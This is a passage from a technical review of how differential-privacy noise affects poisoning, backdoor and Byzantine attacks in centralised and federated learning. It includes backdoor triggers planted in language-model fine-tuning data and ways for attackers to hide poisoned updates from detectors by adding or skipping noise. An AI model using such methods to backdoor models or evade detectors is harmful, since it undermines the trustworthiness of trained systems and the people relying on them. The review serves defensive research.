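|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.5 | 0.920 | 4.32 | 0.31 |
| Artificial | 1 | 0.957 | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| Artificial | 2 | 0.975 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.914 | 27.28 | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 1 | 0.949 | 16.52 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.972 | 9.23 | 0.19 |

The private models were more vulnerable than ordinary ones at every epsilon, and both measures got worse as privacy became stronger. Even the 25th percentile of the vulnerability difference was always at least 1.

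The very large MNIST values need careful interpretation. Five mislabelled copies hardly change a model trained on thousands of digits, so the denominator of $V$ is small and $V$ is large. $V$ also counts errors that the noise causes by itself. If the loss on a target is 0.1 without poison, 0.2 with poison and 0.5 in a private model trained with poison, $V$ is 4, even if the private model's loss would also have been 0.5 without poison.

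Oprea and Jagielski deliberately include the harm from noise, because a misclassification is an error whatever its cause. Ma and colleagues exclude it by comparing poisoned private models with clean private ones.

### Inputs that poison and noise both affect

The study's central result is that the targets most affected by poisoning were also the ones that private models most often got wrong. For each of 100 targets, Oprea and Jagielski measured how much a single poisoned record raised the loss under ordinary training, then counted how many of 250 private models classified the target correctly. The correlation between poisoning damage and private accuracy was −0.96 on the artificial data at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. On MNIST it was −0.83 at $\varepsilon = 1$, with the damage on a logarithmic scale.

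Distance from the boundary probably explains most of this. A few mislabelled copies move the boundary slightly, as does the noise, and the inputs nearest the boundary change sides first. The defence is therefore least reliable for these inputs, which are also the most vulnerable to poisoning.

Later work on neural networks supports half of this link. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained clean models on CIFAR-10 from 100 random starting points and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly over 40 passes through the data. They then ran clean-label attacks that poisoned 1% of the training set. The attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on average for images that the clean models often got wrong. For images that the clean models almost always got right, the rate fell as low as 47.28% for some of the attacker's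 chosen labels. These models were trained without privacy noise, so the experiment does not test whether noise harms the same images.

### Clipping without noise

Oprea and Jagielski suspected that clipping, rather than privacy as such, explained earlier successes with DP-SGD. They trained the MNIST classifier with clipping alone and attacked 20 targets, again with five mislabelled copies each. Without clipping, this model was 95.7% accurate. (Their results for objective perturbation give ordinary training an accuracy of 100% on the same two digits, so the accuracy losses in the two experiments are hard to compare.)

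| Clipping bound | Accuracy | Median vulnerability difference | Share of targets better off than with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | under 25% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | 50% |

Clipping did better than objective perturbation, but at best it helped 12 of the 20 targets. Friendly fire was low, with a median of at most 0.03 even at the much stricter threshold of $T = 0.01$. The median again does not reflect the inputs harmed most, since accuracy at the tightest bound fell by almost eight percentage points while the median stayed at zero.

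These results apply to a linear classifier and one kind of attack. Oprea and Jagielski acknowledge that Sun and colleagues' noise weakened a backdoor more than clipping alone did, and suggest that noise may affect neural network training in ways that do not appear in linear models.

### Why small groups lose more accuracy

Many of the inputs that noise harms belong to groups with few training examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, reduced the number of 8s in MNIST from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each of the other digits. They trained a small neural network with a clipping bound of 1 and a noise multiplier of 0.8, which gave $\varepsilon = 6.23$. Accuracy on 2s fell from 99% to 98%, but accuracy on 8s fell from 97% to 77%. Since 8s make up about a tenth of the test images, the 20-point loss lowers average accuracy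 by only about two points.

They also separated clipping from noise:

| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Length of the average gradient for 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 12 at first, under 1 after 10 passes |
| Clipping only | 93% | 116 at first, under 20 after 50 passes |
| Noise only | 93% | high at first, then falls quickly |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | 170 at first, still 110 after 60 passes |

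With noise alone, the gradients for 8s were long enough to outweigh the noise. Clipping alone shortened them, but they still pointed in the right direction. When the two were combined, clipping made the gradients too short to overcome the noise.

A batch of 256 images contains on average 2.3 of the 8s and about 28 of the 2s. After clipping, the 8s can push the model by at most 2.3 in any direction and the 2s by at most 28, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.8 for both. The limit of 2.3 would also apply to 500 poisoned images in the training set. DP-SGD cannot weaken the poison without also weakening a clean group of the same size whose gradients are just as long.

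Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in other data. In a set of 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, private training reduced gender classification accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. In a federated model trained on Reddit posts, average accuracy was over 18% with noise and 18.3% without it, but the noisy model was worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. The noisy model tended to predict the most common words, so it did better for users with very small vocabularies, which offset the loss in the average.

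A group's accuracy depends on more than its size. In a set of nature photographs, reptiles were a fairly small class, but the private model still classified them well. A large group can also lose accuracy if its examples are varied or complex and so produce large gradients.

### Memorising rare cases

Even within a large class, some examples are the only ones of their kind. A set of bird photographs may contain thousands of sparrows but a single picture of some rare species. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed why a model may have to memorise such examples to be accurate. He defines the memorisation of an example $(x, y)$ as the difference its presence makes to the model's answer:

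$$\text{mem} = \Pr[h(x) = y \mid \text{example included}] - \Pr[h(x) = y \mid \text{example left out}],$$

where $h$ is the trained model. A value near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because it has seen the example.

Differential privacy limits this difference through the same inequality that limits the effect of a single poisoned record. Suppose a ten-class model would label the rare bird correctly 10% of the time when trained without the photograph. At $\varepsilon = 1$, ignoring delta, including the photograph can raise this to at most 27%. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 11%.

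One rare photograph matters little, but a dataset may contain many. Feldman shows that, in his model, the expected error of any learning method is at least

$$\text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{number of one-off examples the model gets wrong}).$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected share of future inputs that belong to a group seen exactly once in training. Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the $i$-th most common group appears in proportion to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group. A method that does not fit these examples has an error about seven percentage points above the minimum. For ten equally common classes, the minimum is about 15%.

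The training procedure cannot determine from one example whether it represents a group that will appear again or is a useless outlier. To learn the useful groups, it has to memorise the outliers too, and sometimes wrong labels. Learning from rare honest examples therefore also makes the model vulnerable to rare poisoned ones.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that it is less certain how well this theory describes ordinary datasets. Feldman's later experiments with Zhang do support the theory, since removing memorised examples from standard image sets made models significantly less accurate.

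A more recent analysis covers differences within a class. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, studied small neural networks trained with DP-SGD. In their upper limit on the error, the part due to noise is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_n}{\Lambda\,\gamma\,\lVert u \rVert},$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\gamma$ is the group's share of the data, $\lVert u \rVert$ is the strength of the feature that identifies the group, and $\Lambda$ falls as clipping shortens the group's gradients more. If $\Lambda$ is equal, a group with half the examples and a feature half as strong has a noise term four times as large. On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 3$, the digits that the private model misread were mostly badly written ones.

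### Reducing the loss of accuracy

Better settings can recover some of the lost accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that larger batches narrowed the gap between 8s and 2s, although epsilon rose. A 2023 study suggested that the gap between groups arises mainly because developers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tabular data and images, with up to 384 combinations of settings. Tuning the private model directly often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but it did not reliably remove the gap. Tuning also weakens privacy somewhat, because the chosen settings depend on the data.

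Google's VaultGemma, the language model that Noor and colleagues used in their test of repeated email addresses, shows how much very large batches can reduce the noise. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained the one-billion-parameter model privately from scratch at $\varepsilon = 2$, using a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the noise multiplier was 0.614. After averaging, the noise in each weight was only about a millionth of the clipping bound, compared with about 0.003 of the bound in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit reader.

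The model was still clearly less accurate than Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. It performed about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Everyday events (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

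The loss was largest on trivia, where many answers depend on facts that rarely appear in the training data. Part of the gap may come from Gemma 3's later design and different training data.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models by having them write encyclopaedia articles and checking the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predated the articles.

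They also measured how often a fact must appear before a model learns it, by training GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At $\varepsilon = 30$, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, the model did not learn even facts that appeared that often. The clipping bound was the same throughout, so the noise caused the difference. The test is harsh because each pass contained only about 580 statements of these facts, too few to average out much noise.

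Pre-training on public data avoids part of the problem, since the model learns much of what it needs before any noise is added. When Ramesh and colleagues privately fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, its knowledge from pre-training stayed almost unchanged, but it learned little that was new. On AI topics from after its pre-training, 32.9% of its claims were correct before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon = 8$.

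The public data also has to resemble the private data. Xu and Chen pre-trained an image network on upright CIFAR-10 photographs and privately fine-tuned it on rotated ones. Accuracy was 91% with no rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees.

### Whether these remedies help against poison

Razmi and colleagues' results suggested that noise defends against backdoors with less loss of clean accuracy when the model is pre-trained. A test on a language model suggests the same when the attack is small. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, which has three billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training records and gave them the label it wanted. Without poison or noise, the model was 95.8% accurate. The table gives the backdoor's success rate, with clean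 accuracy in brackets for the private models.

| Poisoned records | No defence | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% (94.4%) | 1.3% (90.3%) |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% (94.2%) | 2.0% (90.1%) |
| 673 | about 100% | 54.7% (94.1%) | 50.2% (89.5%) |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% (93.8%) | 98.6% (88.1%) |

Noise at $\varepsilon = 8$ almost eliminated the backdoor when 67 records were poisoned and reduced accuracy by less than two points, but it was useless against 3,367 poisoned records. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 1 lowered accuracy by several more points but stopped few additional attacks.

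These results seem more favorable to noise than Oprea and Jagielski's, probably because the attacks differ. A review containing "cf" is otherwise ordinary, and a pre-trained model can classify it easily. Oprea and Jagielski's attacker chose single inputs, and the noise alone caused the model to misclassify some of them.

The accuracy loss is probably uneven here too, though the average doesn't show it. At $\varepsilon = 1$ with 67 poisoned records, the model gave the attacker's label to only 2% of the triggered reviews but misclassified about 10% of clean ones. If the two classes are equally common and the trigger had little effect, the model must have misclassified about 18% of the clean reviews whose true label was the attacker's label.

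Pre-training helps because the model can already distinguish positive from negative language before fine-tuning, but it has to learn the trigger from noisy gradients. Rare correct facts that are missing from the public pre-training data are at the same disadvantage as the trigger, because the model has to learn them from noisy gradients too. Noise during fine-tuning also does not counter poison already in the pre-training data.

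Larger batches give rare honest examples no advantage over poisoned ones. A batch ten times as large contains ten times as many of each, and the same noise multiplier applies to both. A larger dataset can help if the attacker can add only a fixed number of records, because the poison then makes up a smaller share of each batch.

Even at VaultGemma's scale, an epsilon of 2 is about a hundred times too large for a useful guarantee against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack. The gap may be even larger, because the guarantee covers single sequences, a long document can fill several of them, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Sinha and colleagues found no memorised text when they tested about a million training samples, which suggests that isolated records leave little trace, but they did not test whether the same is true of a few hundred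 documents that share a trigger.

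## How noise makes poisoned updates harder to detect

In federated learning, the server can also try to find and discard poisoned updates before averaging the rest. Detectors usually look for updates that differ from the others in length or direction. Client-side noise makes this harder by adding a large random vector to every update, poisoned or not, so that the updates differ mainly by chance.

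Suppose a model has a million weights, each client's gradient has length 1, and each client adds noise of length 100. Many detectors compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Two random vectors in a million dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so if the noise is $r$ times as long as the gradients $g$ and $h$, the similarity of the noisy updates is on average about

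$$\frac{\cos(g, h)}{1 + r^2}.$$

Even two identical gradients then have a similarity of only about 0.0001, while chance alone typically produces values of around 0.001, positive or negative. Distances are no more useful, because two identical gradients end up about 141.42 apart and two opposite ones about 141.44, a difference smaller than the random variation of about 0.1.

The poison can still work because the noise in any one direction is small, here a tenth of the gradient's length, as in the simplified model of a repeated push. A detector that does not know the poison's direction has to compare updates across all million directions.

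### Detectors with and without the attackers' noise

Li and colleagues found this effect when they compared pairs of updates. Without noise, poisoned updates were close together and pointed in similar directions, while an honest and a poisoned update were further apart. When all clients added noise, the similarities fell to near zero for every kind of pair, and the distances became large and overlapped. This fits Wei and colleagues' plots, in which large noise pulled the honest and poisoned groups together. When only the attackers skipped the noise, their updates still resembled one another.

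They then tested six detectors on MNIST. Thirty clients took part in each round, six of them malicious, and each client drew about half of its images from a single digit. The attackers put a white square on half of their images. They either added the same noise as the honest clients or added none.

The detectors work in different ways. DeepSight examines how each client's model behaves, including its predictions. FLAME groups updates by direction, and Krum discards those furthest from the others. FreqFed converts updates into frequencies and groups them by their main components. MESAS combines six statistical measures, and FLShield has clients vote on the candidate models.

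The table shows backdoor success at $\varepsilon = 5$, followed by the shares of poisoned and honest updates that each detector kept.

| Detector | Success, attackers skip noise | Kept (poisoned / honest) | Success, attackers add noise | Kept (poisoned / honest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.95% | all | 96.56% | all |
| DeepSight | 10.66% | 4% / 100% | 95.61% | 100% / 100% |
| FLAME | 11.36% | 2% / 70% | 69.25% | 37% / 59% |
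| MESAS | 99.80% | 89% / 95% | 79.60% | 88% / 78% |
| FLShield | 91.89% | 45% / 44% | 82.19% | 37% / 40% |
| Krum | 99.99% | 98% / 42% | 77.49% | 36% / 57% |
| FreqFed | 100% | 98% / 42% | 12.12% | 7% / 69% |

As expected, DeepSight removed nearly all the poisoned updates when the attackers skipped the noise, but none when they added it. FreqFed did the opposite, keeping 98% of the noise-free poisoned updates and discarding more than half of the honest ones.

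The simplified example suggests why. Two noisy honest updates are about 141 apart, but a noise-free poisoned update is only about 100 from each honest one and very close to the other poisoned ones, so a method that trusts tightly grouped updates tends to keep the poisoned ones. When the attackers also add noise, their updates lose this advantage. At $\varepsilon = 5$, FreqFed could still detect some of the remaining difference between the gradients.

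A developer cannot rely on either result, because the attackers decide whether to add the noise. They would add it against DeepSight and skip it against FreqFed.

### Stronger noise, weaker detection

The results at other noise levels show the conflict more directly. In this table, the attackers add the noise, and each cell gives backdoor success followed by clean accuracy.

| $\varepsilon$ | No detector | FLAME | FreqFed |
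|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.27% / 79.32% | 65.16% / 55.39% | 60.68% / 64.30% |
| 5 | 96.56% / 89.14% | 69.25% / 87.85% | 12.12% / 89.40% |
| 10 | 96.94% / 90.26% | 13.21% / 88.97% | 11.42% / 91.44% |

Without a detector, stronger noise weakened the backdoor and lowered accuracy, as in earlier studies. With FLAME or FreqFed, increasing the noise from $\varepsilon = 10$ to $\varepsilon = 1$ strengthened the backdoor and still lowered accuracy. FreqFed kept 6% of the poisoned updates at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 42% at $\varepsilon = 1$. It also discarded more honest updates at $\varepsilon = 1$, which probably explains part of the lost accuracy.

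FLAME at $\varepsilon = 10$ was the only combination in these tests that kept backdoor success below 15% whether or not the attackers added noise. FLAME adds a little noise of its own, but it probably succeeded here because the clients' noise was too weak to hide the differences between poisoned and clean updates.

Detection also depends on how the data is divided among clients and how many attackers there are. When each client had an even mix of digits, FLAME held backdoor success to 11.04% at $\varepsilon = 5$ even though the attackers added noise. Uneven data makes honest updates differ more from one another, which makes poisoned ones harder to detect. DeepSight did well against six attackers who added no noise, but with only two such attackers, it kept 73% of their updates and the backdoor worked 68.18% of the time.

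On a set of tweets, the attackers' noise made little difference. Five of the six detectors left backdoor success above 98% with or without it. FLAME held backdoor success to 42% with the noise and 48% without it. But the models correctly labeled tweets as positive or negative only about 55% to 65% of the time, so these results are weak evidence about a usable model.

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the MNIST model with no detector had a backdoor success rate of 99.96% and an accuracy of 11.35%. Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test images are 1s, so the model probably classified almost every image as a 1, which was presumably the attackers' target label. If so, the success rate was high more because the model was broken than because it had learned the backdoor well.

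### Adding noise at the server as well

Li and colleagues also show that attackers can exploit the clients' noise to hide poisoned updates, with an average backdoor success rate of 90.3% against the six detectors. To counter this, they added noise at the server on top of the clients' noise. Strong server-side noise cut the attack's success rate on MNIST from 99.91% to 42.45%, but it also cut accuracy from 88.24% to 11.18%, about what guessing would give.

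If only the server adds noise, it can inspect the updates first, but the clients must trust it with them. Secure aggregation, a set of cryptographic methods that reveal only the sum of the updates, removes the need for that trust, but it also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates, so most detectors cannot work.

### Whether stronger privacy helps attackers

Noise makes it harder for a backdoor attacker to teach the model the backdoor, but an untargeted attacker only needs to make the model worse, which noise already does to some extent. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested untargeted attacks on three methods with client-side privacy, using 20 clients. In two of the methods, clients add Gaussian noise to clipped gradients. In the third, LDP-FL, each client replaces every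 weight with one of two values, chosen at random with probabilities that depend on the true weight.

They also tested two forms of robust averaging, which is meant to limit the influence of unusual updates. Multi-Krum averages only the updates closest to their neighbours. The trimmed mean sorts the 20 values of each weight, discards the five highest and five lowest, and averages the rest.

Stronger privacy, which means a lower epsilon, made the attacks more effective. The researchers varied epsilon from about 33 down to 0.75 for the two methods with Gaussian noise. At 0.75, one or two malicious clients out of 20 were enough for a highly effective attack, even with robust averaging. Raising epsilon made the models more accurate and harder to disrupt.

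Noise can make poisoned updates harder to detect when the server uses a trimmed mean, for example. An attacker's value survives only if it falls within the range of values the server keeps. Noise widens that range, so a more harmful value can survive.

The results probably exaggerate the danger from a typical attacker. The strongest attacks assume the malicious clients can read the honest clients' updates before sending their own. The error rates also include the harm done by the noise itself, which is greatest at low epsilon. Even so, robust averaging could fail with much weaker noise. At the default settings, where epsilon was 13 or more for the Gaussian methods, three malicious clients could raise the error rate above 60% under Multi-Krum.

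LDP-FL remained stable at $\varepsilon = 0.674$ but failed to converge at 0.673, with an error rate of about 88.7%. Wang and colleagues call this a critical threshold. However, the change in epsilon alters the two possible values for each weight by less than 0.2%, so the exact threshold probably depends on details of the experiment.

These findings do not contradict those of Naseri and colleagues, whose tests of client-side noise concerned backdoors.

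### Why noise breaks the conditions for robust averaging

A Byzantine client is one that may send the server anything. To tolerate such clients, robust averaging relies on honest updates being close together compared with the length of the true gradient. If the honest updates are widely scattered, an update that points the wrong way can look as normal as the rest.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, calculated what client-side noise does to this condition. Let $V$ be the variance of the honest gradients without noise, $C$ the clipping bound, $d$ the number of weights and $b$ the batch size. With noise, the condition becomes

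$$\frac{\sqrt{V + \dfrac{8\,d\,C^2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 b^2}}}{\lVert \text{true gradient} \rVert} \le k,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget for a single step and $k$ depends on the averaging rule and the share of Byzantine clients. The second term under the root comes from the noise and grows with the number of weights. To keep it under control, the batch size has to grow with $\sqrt{d}$, or the share of Byzantine clients has to shrink.

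Their example is ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million weights. They say each client would need batches of more than 5,000, which is roughly the square root of the number of weights and leaves out the constants. With 10% Byzantine clients, $\varepsilon$ close to 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the full formula gives a batch size of about 17,000 for MDA, the averaging rule they examine most closely. That figure assumes the best case, where the true gradient is as long as clipping allows.

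They also trained a small model with 69 weights to recognise phishing websites, using 11 clients, five of them Byzantine. With batches of 10, the noise alone seriously disrupted training. With batches of 50, the model withstood either the noise or an attack, but the two together did noticeable damage. With batches of 500, it withstood both.

The condition is sufficient for the averaging rule's guarantee but not necessary, so the rule may still work when the condition fails. Guerraoui and colleagues therefore describe the conflict as a practical difficulty rather than a strict impossibility.

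### The minimum cost of combining both defences

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, removed the dependence on that condition. They asked how much error any method must have if it protects records from a curious server and also tolerates Byzantine clients. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them Byzantine, and $m$ records per client, the error is at least on the order of

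$$\underbrace{\frac{d}{n\,(\varepsilon m)^2}}_{\text{privacy}} + \underbrace{\frac{f}{n\,(\varepsilon m)^2}}_{\text{both together}} + \underbrace{\frac{f\,G^2}{n}}_{\text{robustness}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $G$ measures how much the honest clients' data differ.

The first term is the error from privacy alone, and recruiting more clients reduces it. The third is the error from robustness alone, which arises because the server cannot always distinguish a malicious client from an honest one with unusual data. The middle term is the extra error from combining the two, and it does not shrink with more clients if the same share of them is Byzantine. Doubling the number of records per client cuts the first two terms to a quarter but leaves the third unchanged.

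The extra error is smaller than the 2021 result suggested. The middle term is $f/d$ times the first, so with ten Byzantine clients and a million weights it is 100,000 times smaller. But reaching this minimum requires a good averaging rule, and for existing rules such as the median, the best guarantee multiplies the middle term by $d$, making it ten times the first term in this example.

Allouah and colleagues give a method that matches the minimum up to a logarithmic factor. Each client sends a running average of its noisy gradients. The server checks every possible group of $n - f$ clients and averages the group whose updates vary least in their most variable direction. With 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, there are about 17 trillion groups to check, so the method is practical only on a small scale. The proof that it matches the minimum covers strongly convex problems, which have a single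 best solution, but training a neural network is generally not strongly convex.

The theory measures average error on the honest clients' data, which, like clean accuracy, does not reveal a backdoor.

The conflict also depends on who adds the noise. Allouah and colleagues cite 2022 results showing that privacy and robustness can help each other when clients trust the server, for example through group privacy.

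### Adding noise after clipping

Gu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *DP-BREM*, designed a method for both aims that adds noise only after the server has limited each client's influence. It builds on an earlier defence called Learning From History, which uses each client's past gradients as well as its current one. In round $t$, client $i$ combines its new gradient $g_{t,i}$ with its previous running average, called momentum:

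$$m_{t,i} = (1-\beta)\,g_{t,i} + \beta\,m_{t-1,i}.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, independent random variation shrinks to about 23% of its original size, while a push that a client repeats every round keeps its full strength. Honest clients' updates therefore become more alike, and small but persistent attacks stand out more.

The server compares each client's momentum with the shared momentum from the previous round, $\tilde{m}_{t-1}$, and clips the difference to length $C$. It then adds the clipped differences together, adds noise $z_t$ once, and divides by the number of clients $n$:

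$$\tilde{m}_t = \tilde{m}_{t-1} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i} \text{clip}_C\!\left(m_{t,i} - \tilde{m}_{t-1}\right) + z_t\right).$$

Clients also clip the gradient of each record, which limits how much noise the server needs for record-level privacy. The server adds this noise last, so it does not affect the comparison between clients. The total noise is also smaller, because if 100 clients each added their own, the sum would have ten times the standard deviation of one client's noise.

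The table gives the paper's formulas, ignoring constants, for how the error grows with the number of Byzantine clients. In these formulas, $\rho$ measures the variation among honest gradients and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the length of the noise. The table also includes an example with $\rho = 1$ and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma = 100$.

| Where the noise is | Error grows as | No Byzantine clients | Ten Byzantine clients |
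|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | $\rho\sqrt{1+f}$ | 1 | 3.3 |
| Clients' gradients | $(\rho+\sqrt{d}\,\sigma)\sqrt{1+f}$ | 101 | 335 |
| Summed momentum (DP-BREM) | $\rho\sqrt{1+f+\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}$ | 10.0 | 10.5 |

With client-side noise, the attackers multiply an already large error. With DP-BREM, they add little to the error that the noise causes.

Gu and colleagues tested DP-BREM on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 3$, and on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, at $\varepsilon = 4$. They used label flipping and three untargeted attacks. Without attackers, DP-BREM was almost as accurate as ordinary private training with clipping. As the number of attackers grew, it generally lost less accuracy than the five other private methods. The version with client-side noise lost accuracy sharply.

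On FEMNIST at $\varepsilon = 2$, however, ordinary private training with clipping did better. Gu and colleagues suggest that momentum limits how much the model can learn from each new round, so strong noise does more harm. They did not test backdoors, and their results for untargeted attacks may not carry over, because an attacker whose momentum stays within distance $C$ of the shared momentum still contributes in full.

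DP-BREM took 8% to 16% more computing time per client than training with neither defence. It requires clients to trust the server, but a second version, DP-BREM+, removes that requirement with cryptography. In DP-BREM+, the server sees only the noisy total, and the clients generate the noise together so that none of them can control it. The measured computing times do not include this cryptography.

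The clipping bound $C$ is still hard to choose. The table shows accuracy on FEMNIST at $\varepsilon = 4$ under two of the untargeted attacks. IPM's updates differ greatly from honest ones, while MTB's are closer to them.

| Attack | $C = 0.5$ | $C = 1$ | $C = 2$ | $C = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| IPM, 10% of clients | 40.7% | 52.4% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| IPM, 20% of clients | 6.0% | 30.5% | 43.6% | 39.2% |
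| MTB, 10% of clients | 59.1% | 60.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| MTB, 20% of clients | 55.4% | 53.7% | 47.7% | 42.6% |

With 20% malicious clients, the tightest bound gave the best result against MTB and by far the worst against IPM. Without an attack, the bound made little difference, so a developer who tuned it on clean data would not learn which value to use.

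## Noise that shrinks as the gradients shrink

Wei and colleagues propose replacing constant noise with noise that shrinks along with the honest gradients. In their scheme, dynamic perturbation, each client measures its gradients at every step and adds noise in proportion to the longest one. This comes from the group's privacy research, which aimed to prevent attackers from reconstructing training images from gradients. *Gradient Leakage Attack Resilient Deep Learning* (2021) introduced the idea for centralised training, and *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (2023) adapted it to federated learning.

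### How the scheme works

The developer chooses a clipping bound $C$ and a noise scale $\sigma_t$ for each round $t$. The noise scale does the job of the noise multiplier in DP-SGD, except that it multiplies a measured length instead of $C$. For each batch, a client takes these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of each example and clip it to length $C$.
2. Find the length of the longest clipped gradient in the batch. This is the sensitivity $S$.
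3. Average the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t S$ in every coordinate.
4. Move the weights against the result.

After its last batch, the client sends the total change in its weights to the server. In symbols,

$$S = \min\!\left(C,\ \max_i \lVert g_i \rVert\right), \qquad \text{noise} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t^2 S^2 I).$$

With $C = 4$ and a noise scale of 6, constant noise has a standard deviation of 24 at every step. If the longest gradient in a batch has length 0.5, the dynamic scheme adds noise of only 3. If any gradient is longer than 4, clipping makes $S$ equal to 4 and the two methods add the same noise. (The 2023 paper is inconsistent about step 3. Its pseudocode adds noise to the average, but its text adds separate noise to each gradient first, which for a batch of five would leave less than half as much.)

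The noise scale can also fall from round to round. *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* gives four schedules, each starting from $\sigma_0$:

| Schedule | Noise scale in round $t$ | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\sigma_0(1-\gamma_1 t)$ | falls by the same amount every round |
| Staircase | $\sigma_0(1-\gamma_2\lfloor t/\Gamma\rfloor)$ | falls by the same amount every $\Gamma$ rounds |
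| Exponential | $\sigma_0 e^{-\gamma_3 t}$ | falls by the same percentage every round |
| Cyclic | $\frac{\sigma_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,((t-1) \bmod P)}{P}\right)$ | falls, then returns to $\sigma_0$ every $P$ rounds |

The constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$ control how fast the noise decays. If the noise scale falls from 15 to 4.85 over 100 rounds, it is about 9.9 at round 50 on the linear schedule and 8.5 on the exponential one. As written, the cyclic formula brings the noise almost to zero at the end of each cycle, so the experiments presumably used a minimum noise level.

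The first noise scale must be large enough to prevent image reconstruction, so it has to satisfy $\sigma_0 \ge C\sigma/S$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed scale that has withstood reconstruction attacks in tests and $S$ is the length of the longest gradient. With $C = 4$, $\sigma = 6$ and $S = 2$, the starting scale must be at least 12, which gives the same noise of 24 as the fixed method. The last noise scale cannot be too small, because each step uses more of the privacy budget as the scale falls. The developer also has to keep the noise low enough for the model to learn.

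### Accuracy without poisoning

Wei and colleagues compared dynamic noise with fixed noise on unpoisoned data, at $C = 4$ and $\sigma = 6$. The dynamic noise scale fell exponentially to 3.

| Data | No noise | Fixed noise | Dynamic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0% | 95.6% | 97.7% |
| Clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) | 86.1% | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.4% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
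| Faces | 69.5% | 64.9% | 68.3% |

Dynamic noise recovered 2.8 of the 3.5 percentage points lost on the clothing pictures, but only 0.9 of the 4.1 points lost on CIFAR-10. Image reconstruction failed under both kinds of noise.

Measuring the gradients matters much more than the decay schedule. *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* tested the two changes separately at the same nominal epsilon, about 0.82 for digits and CIFAR-10 and 0.64 for faces.

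| Noise | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 95.6% | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| Measured sensitivity, constant $\sigma$ | 97.9% | 64.5% | 68.3% |
| Measured sensitivity, exponential decay | 98.3% | 64.6% | 68.4% |

In centralised training on digits, Wei also tested decay without measured sensitivity. Decay raised accuracy from 95.96% to 96.14% at best, whereas measured sensitivity without decay raised it to 97.73%.

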